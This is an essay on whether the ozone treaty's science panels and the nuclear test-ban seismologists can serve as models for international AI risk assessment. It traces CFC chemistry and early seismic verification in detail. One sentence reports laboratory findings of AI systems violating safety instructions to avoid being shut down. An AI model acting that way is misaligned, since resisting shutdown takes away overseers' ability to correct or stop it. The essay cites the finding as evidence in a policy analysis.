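# Assessing AI risks that have no observational record: how far ozone and seismic treaty panels can serve as a model

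## Treaty science panels, AI panels and the argument from missing data

A treaty panel is a standing or appointed group of experts whose findings inform the decisions of states under an international agreement. Many agreements on technical subjects have one. Governments that have promised one another to phase out a chemical or stop testing a weapon need to know the current state of the problem and whether the others are keeping their promises, and diplomats cannot find that out by themselves.

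Proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) often include a science panel. The precedents that keep coming up are the panels that advise governments under the ozone treaty and the seismologists who designed the monitoring for the nuclear test ban. Instruments can detect ozone loss and underground explosions, but some of the gravest dangers people fear from AI would come from systems that nobody has built. Those dangers have no observational record, meaning that nobody has measured the harm, or the process that causes it, in real events. Can a panel say anything about them that governments would believe?

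### What a treaty panel does

A scientific panel of this kind mostly reads and sums up research, and others make the rules. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace this arrangement to 1955, when the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the effects of atomic radiation (UNSCEAR). The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation but leaves safety standards to bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which use its findings. Velasco and colleagues think this separation explains much of the committee's standing, because it kept the science neutral when the governments reading it distrusted each other.

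The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, tried to win trust in a different way. Scientists write its assessments, but the representatives of 195 governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This commits governments to the findings, but it is slow. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) say the whole process takes five to seven years.

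Under the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments control the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Article 6*, in the treaty text from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires members to review their controls at least every four years and to first convene panels of experts, who report within a year. UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer* lists three panels: a scientific panel on the state of the ozone layer, a panel on the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a technology panel on substitutes and their costs. Members of the technology panel serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. They do not recommend policy, and their reports must reflect minority views. The scientific panel's next report, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* from NOAA (the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere),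 is due at the end of 2026.

The seismologists started work long before there was a treaty. On 22 July 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could jointly detect and identify seismic events, because a well-buried nuclear explosion can be detected only by the tremor it causes. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), written by a member of the group, lists participants in its early sessions from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Poland and both Germanys. Their task was to specify a network of stations, the links for sending data, and the centres that would process it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed twenty years later, with a monitoring system that includes 170 seismic stations, according to *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (National Academies, 1997).

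The ozone and seismic panels do rather different jobs. The ozone panels assess a harm and ways to reduce it, and they report to governments that already have a treaty and a deadline for reviewing it. The seismologists were asked whether instruments could detect a nuclear test, not whether tests were dangerous. A treaty limiting AI would need both kinds of help, because someone would have to judge how dangerous a kind of system is and someone would have to work out how to tell whether a country is secretly building it. Worries about missing data apply mostly to judging danger, so the ozone panels are the closer precedent.

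### The bodies that now assess AI

Two international bodies already produce scientific assessments of AI. The newer one is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution of 26 August, sets out its mandate. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose their conflicts of interest. The panel must synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also produce shorter thematic briefs where it sees a need.

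Military AI is outside the remit of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. This matters because the seismologists' whole subject was weapons testing, and a rival's military AI is presumably one of the things a government would most like a treaty to cover. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) interprets the exclusion as also covering the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, so far as it concerns the military domain.

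The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist. Two members come from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva, and the United Nations (2026) has announced the first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report is based on what the panel calls a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it.

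The older body is the team behind the International AI Safety Report. According to Pouget and colleagues, the British government commissioned this report on the state of the science at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026. A writing team of over 30 people had full discretion over the content, while an advisory panel, with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. Like the UN panel, the team makes no policy recommendations.

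Its scope is narrower, though, and the second edition narrowed it further. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while the second concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm. Bengio and colleagues write that others are more uncertain but could be severe, and these make the ozone panels a questionable precedent.

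The two bodies are not fully independent of each other. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two bodies should therefore count for somewhat less than agreement between bodies with no people in common.

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel belongs to a treaty that limits AI, though drafts of such a treaty exist. The Safety Report has a summit mandate, and the UN panel has a General Assembly resolution, which the Assembly's record lists as adopted without a vote. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms during its eighty-second session, which opens in 2027. Governments that let the resolution pass did not commit themselves to accept the panel's findings. Governments that receive an ozone report must then review their controls,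 whereas the UN panel's report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies and others discuss AI but need not decide anything.

The UN panel's design is closer to that of the ozone technology panel than to that of the IPCC, with which, as Velasco and colleagues note, people often compare it. Its experts sit as individuals, and governments do not approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this design. They wanted the UN to write its reports together with governments, as the IPCC does, and to leave the science of advanced AI to a separate annual report by independent academics. They warned that a purely scientist-led process under the UN might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still fail to gain the legitimacy that only the involvement of member states brings. The Assembly chose a scientist-led panel anyway,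 and it is too early to say whether the warning was right.

### The Commission on Frontier AI

The idea of copying the ozone panels is older than either body's first publication. In July 2023, a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities outlined four institutions the world might need (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). One was a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* named the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart (IPBES) and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel as possible models.

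They argued that experts disagree deeply about advanced AI, even about whether it could cause human extinction, and that the disagreement may get worse as the effects of AI multiply. Some of the dangers may call for international action before they occur, but governments cannot easily prepare without a widely accepted account of where the technology is heading. In their view, a representative group of experts who could agree on even part of such an account would be a promising first step.

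Ho and colleagues saw two big obstacles to an AI commission. The first was that the nature of future AI capabilities is hard to predict, and there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for a commission to assess. They contrasted this with the latest IPCC assessment, which 234 scientists from 66 states had written, drawing on some 14,000 papers. The second was politics, and each obstacle makes the other worse. If governments nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, an AI commission would have no robust discipline like climate science to buffer it against political interests.

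They suggested remedies, which were for the commission to hold conferences, publish research agendas and begin with a shared conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. They thought the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a commission, especially one with broad political representation, might fail to build a consensus. Less formal panels that could move faster might be needed instead.

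Time and money can fix a shortage of research, and to some extent they have. The United Nations panel's preliminary report cites more than 380 works, though many concern jobs, languages or schooling rather than catastrophic risk. It is harder to see what would fix the lack of anything to study, because a conference cannot produce measurements of a system that does not exist. A sceptic can use that fact to make a much stronger objection than the one Ho and colleagues raised against themselves.

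### The objection, premise by premise

Pouget and colleagues supply a good deal of the material for it. They hold that the impacts of AI are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled in geopolitics. Information about what current systems can do is not available in any systematic form, and companies guard much of the data that matters. Predicting how the technology will develop is harder still. Neither they nor Ho and colleagues conclude that international panels are a mistake; both groups want well-designed ones. But the same observations fit into an argument against the ozone and seismic precedents:

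1. The ozone and seismic panels had authority because they worked from measurements of what they judged.
2. An AI panel would judge systems not yet built, so it has no such measurements.
3. Without such measurements, a panel cannot reach findings that rival states accept.

Therefore the ozone and seismic panels are a poor model for an AI panel.

This argument has considerable merit. When an American and a Soviet seismologist disagreed about a tremor, they could go back to the seismograms. Two experts who disagree about what a future AI system would do can offer little except their reasoning, which a suspicious government can attribute to the expert's nationality or employer. The IPCC's experience also supports the argument. Pouget and colleagues single out assigning likelihoods to future scenarios as a step where political interests can dilute the science, and they note that critics have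 accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. An AI panel asked for similar likelihoods would have far less evidence to work from than the IPCC, which has a vast store of measurements.

Still, each premise claims more than it first seems to. Premise 1 is a claim about causes. The ozone and seismic experts had measurements, but governments may have listened to them for other reasons, such as their lack of power to regulate anyone, which is the explanation Velasco and colleagues favour for the radiation committee. Pouget and colleagues, however, think that committee can manage with so little government involvement partly because radiation science is fairly stable. If they are right, the effects of good data and good institutional design are hard to separate, and working out how much each contributed will require the detailed history.

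Premise 2 conflates two kinds of missing data. Some data exists, but companies hold it. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. To improve access, Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries, who would collect sensitive information from companies and anonymise it before passing it on. Other data does not exist, because the system it would describe does not exist. Only this second gap supports the premise, since companies could fill the first by sharing what they hold.

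The premise also applies to only part of an AI panel's work. AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud with AI-generated voices have already happened, and a panel can study them much as it would study any other harm. The objection applies to dangers such as the loss of human control over an AI system, or a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help. The UN panel reported studies in which AI progressively lowers the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but it placed AI-assisted pandemics among the topics on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, because the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

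Premise 3 makes the strongest claim and has the least support. Even if the ozone panels got their authority from measurements, it does not follow that a panel can get authority only that way. A panel might, for example, confine itself to conditional findings of the form "if these assumptions hold, this follows", which two rival governments could both accept while disagreeing about how likely the assumptions are. It is unclear whether governments would give such findings much attention, but premise 3 holds only if they would not.

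Much also hangs on the word "measurements", which lumps together kinds of evidence that differ a great deal in strength:

- *A record of the harm* consists of measurements of the damage itself. The yearly observations of the ozone hole are an example; WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes a recent one (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization).
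- *A record of the cause* consists of measurements of whatever produces the harm, such as the level of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica. WMO puts the fall since the peak around 2000 at about a third, relative to levels before the ozone hole.
- *Component evidence* consists of measurements of one step in the chain that would lead to a harm, when the whole chain has never run. In laboratory settings, the United Nations panel reports, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
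- *An analogue* is an observed event that resembles the unobserved one in some respects. The seismic group ran its large tests mainly on natural earthquakes, as Console recalls, and not on nuclear explosions.

An observational record consists of records of both a harm and its cause. A harm that has never occurred has no record of its own, but every other kind of evidence about it can exist. The objection therefore depends on what counts as a measurement. If only a record of the harm counts, premise 2 is true, but it is equally true of every unprecedented danger, and premise 1 must mean that the ozone and seismic experts had such a record when governments began to rely on them. If component evidence and analogues also count, premise 1 is easier to defend, but premise 2 may well be false. The sceptic needs one meaning of "measurements" that makes both premises true.

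Each premise therefore needs testing. The history of the ozone findings and seismic monitoring is relevant to premise 1, and what researchers can now measure about AI is relevant to premise 2. The best test cases for premise 3 are nuclear winter (the feared cooling of the climate after a nuclear war) and the IPCC's emissions scenarios, because in both cases scientists reported to governments on futures nobody had observed.

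## Ozone: theory first, measurements later

Premise 1 is that the ozone panels had authority because they worked from measurements of what they judged. This is fairly easy to check against the dates. In 1974 two chemists predicted that a family of industrial gases would destroy ozone. No one published a measurement of large ozone loss that other scientists came to accept until 1985. In the meantime, several expert panels reported on the danger, the United States banned the gases from most spray cans, and governments signed a convention to protect the ozone layer.

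### The chlorine cycle

The gases are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere reacts with them. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know where they end up. Earlier measurements had found roughly as much CFC in the air as industry had ever made, so the gases were evidently piling up. Molina and Rowland worked out that they would drift into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through a pair of reactions:

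- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which could otherwise have helped form new ozone. This reaction produces ordinary O₂ and frees the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle. Cicerone calls the number of cycles the chain length in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, a paper from the early 1980s. With a chain length of 10,000, a substance present at parts per billion can control another at ten parts per million. The chain stops when a chlorine atom takes hydrogen from methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone. A hydroxyl radical (OH) can later break up the hydrogen chloride and free the chlorine.

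Nobody had observed this happening in the stratosphere, but Molina and Rowland had plenty of measurements. They had measured how strongly the two main CFCs absorb ultraviolet light. Other laboratories had measured the reaction rates, and world production in 1972 was about 0.8 million tonnes. To judge how serious the effect might be, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with nitric oxide pollution from high-flying aircraft. Other researchers had calculated that one forecast level of this pollution would cut ozone by 6%. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as there were nitric oxide molecules in that forecast, and laboratory rates suggested that chlorine destroys ozone more efficiently. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine account of the controversy, puts their prediction at a 7 to 13% decline over the next hundred years.

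They also pointed out that because CFCs rise slowly, any effect on ozone would probably keep growing for a while after it was observed. Recovery would be slow even if industry cut its releases, because the gases last 40 to 150 years. They acknowledged that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, which was a large gap. Chemists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surface of particles in the stratosphere.

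### A decade of changing estimates

The US National Academy of Sciences, whose committees advise the federal government, repeatedly estimated how much of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if industry kept releasing CFCs at roughly the current rate. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, gives 7.5% for the Academy's 1976 report and 16.5% for its 1979 report, with half of the loss expected within thirty years. The Academy's estimate fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. Those figures are for CFCs alone. Carbon dioxide and methane tend to increase ozone, and by 1984, according to Reason, the Academy had concluded that total ozone might rise.

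These swings came mostly from chemists' revisions to laboratory reaction rates, which changed the models' results, rather than from new observations of ozone. Cicerone's paper appeared in the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the Academy's third report in the series, as an appendix that did not represent the committee's own view. Cicerone estimated a loss of perhaps 6% and listed five changes to the chemical data since 1979. Together they reduced the calculated amount of hydroxyl below 30 kilometres. With less hydroxyl to break up hydrogen chloride, more of the chlorine stays harmless and the predicted ozone loss shrinks. Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating.

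This made it harder to persuade governments to act on the figures. According to a British government report mentioned by Jacobs, scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such estimates to mean much. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the chemistry involved at least 192 reactions and another 48 driven by light, and that most of the improved measurements happened to lower the estimates. Rowland complained to the newspaper that the CFC industry had "jumped all over those low numbers" to justify continued production.

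The argument was about the size of the effect, though, and there was a good deal of component evidence for the mechanism. In Cicerone's judgement, field measurements had generally borne out every element of Molina and Rowland's hypothesis. Balloon instruments had found chlorine atoms and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, and Cicerone saw no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at around 40 kilometres. The total loss was much harder to calculate, because extra ozone might form lower down and offset much of it.

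A burst of protons from the sun in August 1972 gave researchers an analogue. The protons struck the atmosphere at high latitudes and produced nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone in the same kind of cycle as chlorine. A satellite recorded an almost immediate fall in ozone that lasted several weeks, and calculations reproduced most of it closely. The episode did not involve CFCs, but it confirmed that a catalytic cycle can deplete ozone in the real stratosphere.

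Evidence of actual ozone loss was much weaker. One researcher reported that the same satellite had measured a loss of nearly 9% at 40 kilometres between 1971 and 1977, but others doubted that the instrument had stayed stable for that long. Aircraft exhaust produces ozone in the lower atmosphere, and Cicerone noted that growth in air traffic could have hidden a 1.5% loss higher up.

Some governments acted anyway. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* lists the American decisions. In July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a case brought by an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, citing too little evidence that CFCs harm the ozone layer. In September 1976 the Academy endorsed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two other federal agencies nevertheless proposed a phase-out of CFCs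 in aerosols the following month, and in November, as the magazine *Resources* reported, the Commission granted a petition from the same group. The ban on CFC aerosols followed in October 1978.

The commission reversed its refusal after an expert committee reviewed the theory and found it sound, although nobody had established a loss of ozone in the meantime. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulation, so governments probably differed in how much proof they wanted before acting.

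International assessment also started without a record of the harm. UNEP's Committee on the Ozone Layer met in Paris in November 1979 and assessed ozone depletion and its impacts, using new American and British reports. Policy decisions in these years did not follow the estimates closely. The American ban came before the alarming estimate of 1979, and governments signed their first ozone treaty soon after the reassuring estimate of 1984.

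### From Vienna to the Ozone Trends Panel

Over the next three years, evidence about the damage and evidence about its cause arrived at different times.

| Date | Event | Known about the damage | Known about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention | No agreed measurement of a loss due to CFCs | A well-tested theory, laboratory rates, and chlorine detected in the stratosphere |
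| May 1985 | British scientists publish the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole | A springtime loss of about 40% over Antarctica | Chlorine under suspicion, but no known reactions that could act so fast |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole | Direct measurements from inside the hole | High chlorine monoxide where ozone is low; results not yet public |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | Satellite confirmation of the hole; losses elsewhere still in dispute | Chlorine the leading explanation for the hole, with rivals still standing |
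| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel reports | Losses over the northern mid-latitudes as well | Chlorine from CFCs mainly responsible for the hole |

The Vienna Convention committed its members to cooperate on research and to take appropriate measures, but it set no limit on any chemical. The science behind it still rested largely on models. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, applied models to scenarios for a perturbed atmosphere for the 1985 international assessment, and its results were conditional on those scenarios.

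Two months after the signing, the British team reported an ozone loss that no model had predicted. The loss was so large that the scientists had at first suspected their instruments and held the data back. Satellite readings then confirmed a hole about the size of the continental United States.

The models had missed it because of the gap that Molina and Rowland had acknowledged in 1974. In the dark Antarctic winter the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form, and on the surface of the cloud particles two harmless chlorine compounds react with each other:

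- HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms, and ozone levels collapse within weeks. Modellers had treated hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂) as reservoirs that keep chlorine from destroying ozone. Cicerone had noted in the Academy's 1982 volume that nobody had yet positively detected chlorine nitrate in the atmosphere.

Chemists proposed reactions of this kind in 1986. Some researchers instead thought that changing winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen oxides formed at the peak of the solar cycle. These explanations implied different conditions inside the hole, so measurements could distinguish between them. In August and September 1987 a high-altitude NASA aircraft flew from southern Chile into the hole, at about 18 kilometres. Inside, chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred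 times its normal level, and by mid-September ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide climbed. Nitrogen oxides were scarce, which was strong evidence against the solar explanation.

Delegates in Montreal adopted the protocol while those flights were still under way. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, although nobody had yet established the cause of the only large ozone loss measured so far. The scientific case for the cuts was still the old prediction of a slow, global decline. The delegates all knew about the hole, and it very likely influenced their decision, but they had no panel finding that CFCs had caused it.

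Six months later, after rechecking the satellite and ground records, the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by about 2 to 3% since 1969. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Particles also mattered outside Antarctica. In 1991, models with only gas reactions still gave much smaller mid-latitude losses for the 1980s than instruments had measured. Models that included reactions on particles reproduced most of the northern loss in summer and about half of it in winter.

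### Monitoring under the treaty

Once the protocol was in force, the panels' work came much closer to what premise 1 describes. Four panels reported in 1989, on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) combined their findings for a working group that had to recommend amendments, and set out options such as a complete CFC phase-out without controls on a related solvent, methyl chloroform. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. The chronology in the science panel's 2022 assessment, which NOAA publishes online, lists five more rounds of treaty changes between 1995 and 2016.

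Even now, the record of the cause (chlorine) is much clearer than the record of the harm (ozone loss), so chlorine gives governments a better measure of whether the treaty is working. The amount of chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by 11.5% from its peak in 1993 to 2020. Ozone outside the polar regions rose by about 0.3% per decade from 1996 to 2020, but the uncertainty is at least as large as the rise, so the panel has low confidence in recovery outside the Antarctic. The ozone hole also varies a lot from year to year. NOAA (2026) attributes this year's greater loss to weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

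The record of ozone-depleting gases in the atmosphere also exposed cheating. By 2010 the treaty had ended nearly all permitted production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that its concentration was falling more slowly than it should, which meant that someone was still releasing it. According to the panel's 2022 assessment, emissions had risen from about 57,000 tonnes in 2012 to 78,000 in 2017. Scientists used data from regional monitoring stations to trace a large share to eastern China. Emissions then fell to about 47,000 tonnes in 2020. The decline in that region accounts for roughly 60% of the drop (±30 percentage points). The panel estimates that the unreported production will delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years.

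Government declarations would not have revealed this, but atmospheric monitoring works only where there are stations. The panel could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had stopped, partly because of gaps in the network. For HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls, atmospheric measurements implied emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, while industry and government figures implied 2,200. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged one another to share data on this discrepancy but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) relays WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

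Measurements can also overturn the treaty's own assumptions. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments granted the exemption assuming that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Reimann and colleagues find that continuing industrial emissions are holding back the ozone layer's recovery.

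### A danger with no record

The ozone panel has recently had to assess stratospheric aerosol injection, which nobody has done at scale. The proposal is to cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles, usually sulphur compounds, in the stratosphere. In November 2019 the parties asked the panel to examine how this could affect ozone, and the 2022 assessment was the first to devote a chapter to the subject.

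The chapter's main results are conditional. If someone had begun injecting sulphur in 2020 and cooled the planet by 0.5°C within twenty years, October ozone over Antarctica would fall by about 58 Dobson units, give or take 20, to near the lowest values of the 1990s. (Dobson units measure the total ozone overhead, and 300 is a typical value.) In a more extreme scenario, where injections offset almost 5°C of warming by 2100, the ozone hole recovers 25 to 50 years late and winter ozone over the northern mid-latitudes increases. The panel did not put a probability on anyone choosing either course.

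The panel was also frank about how uncertain the numbers are. Seven models' estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed to cool the Earth by 1°C ranged from 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. The panel treated volcanic eruptions as useful but imperfect analogues for checking the models. Nobody had robustly quantified ozone loss over the Arctic, and the necessary laboratory studies of materials other than sulphur did not exist.

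The parties evidently want more of this. The 2026 assessment covers aerosol injection again, and new simulations have appeared since the last one, including a multi-model study by Bednarz (2026). NOAA has released the 55-page executive summary ahead of the full report.

This chapter is the closest the ozone panels have come to what an AI panel would have to do. It is an encouraging example, but a fairly easy one. The injection would be new, but scientists have decades of measurements of how ozone, chlorine and sulphur behave in the stratosphere. The parties have also not had to give anything up because of the chapter, so it is a weak test of whether rival governments would accept such findings if they had to.

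### How much rested on theory

If "measurements" means a record of the harm, premise 1 is false for the early ozone panels. Their reports supported a national ban and a convention before there was an accepted record of ozone loss. The Montreal Protocol is a mixed case, because scientists had recorded the loss by then but still disputed its cause.

Theory on its own arguably achieved little. CFCs in spray cans were easy to restrict because manufacturers had other propellants, and the Vienna Convention set no limits. Governments agreed to eliminate CFCs only after the Trends Panel had reported. The panels had some influence before there was an observational record, but their influence seems to have grown as measurements accumulated.

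Premise 1 is much closer to the truth if component evidence also counts. From the start, the theory used measurements of reaction rates, ultraviolet absorption and CFC levels, and within a few years researchers had found the predicted forms of chlorine in the stratosphere. This component evidence was unusually good because chlorine monoxide reacts with oxygen in a flask just as it does 30 kilometres up, provided the temperature and pressure match. An American, British or Soviet laboratory could therefore repeat the measurement, and everyone could apply the result to the real atmosphere. Even so, researchers failed to predict the worst of the damage because nobody had measured one kind of reaction. The experts were right that CFCs were dangerous, but in 1984, a year before the discovery of the ozone hole, their best estimate of the danger was their lowest yet.

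## Seismic monitoring: a measured signal and one poorly measured case

The seismologists look like a better fit for premise 1, since an underground explosion shakes the ground and seismometers record the shaking. But when governments first asked experts whether instruments could police a test ban, the experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. That was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. (One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

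### One explosion to reason from

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts generally agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air and the sea, but underground explosions were much harder to detect. In a report on how a country might conceal its tests, the American physicists Brown and Bethe noted that full containment underground, which engineers had devised to prevent fallout, might also be the most effective way to hide a test.

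Even Rainier's record was hard to interpret. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the explosion only up to 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that the Alaskan seismogram contains many signals of about the same size within 24 hours. Roughly ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's, so a monitoring system has to distinguish explosions from earthquakes as well as detect them.

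The experts accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P wave, should begin by moving the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake should begin by moving it down at some of them. Two American physicists calculated that this "first motion" test would need about 650 stations to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Both sides eventually recommended a system based on a British plan for 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten seismometers. They expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

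This estimate lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States set off several more underground explosions, in a series called Hardtack II. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a record of officials discussing the results that winter, puts the strongest part of the signal at about 60% of what they had expected based on Rainier. First motion was also harder to make out. A working group of seismologists concluded, from data it admitted were inadequate, that the Geneva statements about 5-kiloton explosions were closer to true for explosions of about 20 kilotons. The ability to detect explosions had hardly changed, but telling them from earthquakes now looked much more difficult.

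### The same data, two conclusions

Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides finally met to discuss it in November 1959, they had measurements from the same five explosions, and they still disagreed about how magnitude depends on yield. (Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of how strong the seismic waves are, and yield is the energy of the explosion.) Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, gives the two formulas, with M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

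- American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

At one kiloton these differ by about half a unit of magnitude, which matters a lot because weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists estimated 7,400 and later 3,000.

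The scientists disagreed largely about which measurements to include. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko excluded readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's upper mantle weakens the waves. The Americans used every reading and accused Riznichenko of distorting the numbers. Riznichenko implied that they had picked the magnitude scale that suited them. Barth found that the scientists' positions matched their nationalities, even though the American delegation included both supporters and opponents of a test ban. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

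In 1959 the rivals re-examined the seismograms and ended up disagreeing more than before. This is a problem for the sceptic, whose argument relies on measurements to settle disputes between rivals.

More measurements eventually corrected both sides. A later formula for explosions in wet volcanic rock at the Nevada site gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet figures. In 1959, Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, it was clear the true number was about zero.

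Most of the improvement in telling explosions from earthquakes came from better methods. The first motion of a seismic wave proved a very unreliable test because background noise often hides it. In the early 1960s seismologists found that comparing P waves with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, worked much better. When their P waves are the same size, earthquakes produce far stronger surface waves than explosions do. In one set of data from Nevada, the earthquakes' surface waves were on average more than six times larger.

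The quarrel also led to more funding for seismology. An American panel looking for ways to improve the system called for much more basic research. Its findings, in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, had "all the limitations of that small sample of nuclear test conditions". US government funding rose more than thirtyfold, and part of it paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. This expansion came too late for the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

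### The Group of Scientific Experts

By the time the Group of Scientific Experts started work in 1976, seismologists had many more underground explosions to study. The group worked mostly on how dozens of countries could pool their recordings quickly enough to locate an event together. It tried out its methods, mostly on natural earthquakes, in three large technical tests, GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3.

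GSETT-1 ran from 15 October to 15 December 1984, according to North and Basham's *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts* (1985). Stations mainly exchanged short lists of measurements, such as each signal's arrival time and strength, over the links that weather services use. The group adopted its report to the Conference on Disarmament by consensus, which American and Soviet seismologists had been unable to do in 1959. Consensus was no doubt easier because the group was describing how well a data exchange had worked, rather than deciding whether a test ban was safe to sign.

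In GSETT-2 the stations also sent the recorded waveforms, so that analysts elsewhere could examine them. The Conference on Disarmament received data on the main phase, in which 34 countries supplied recordings from 60 stations for 42 days in the spring of 1991. Experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the recordings.

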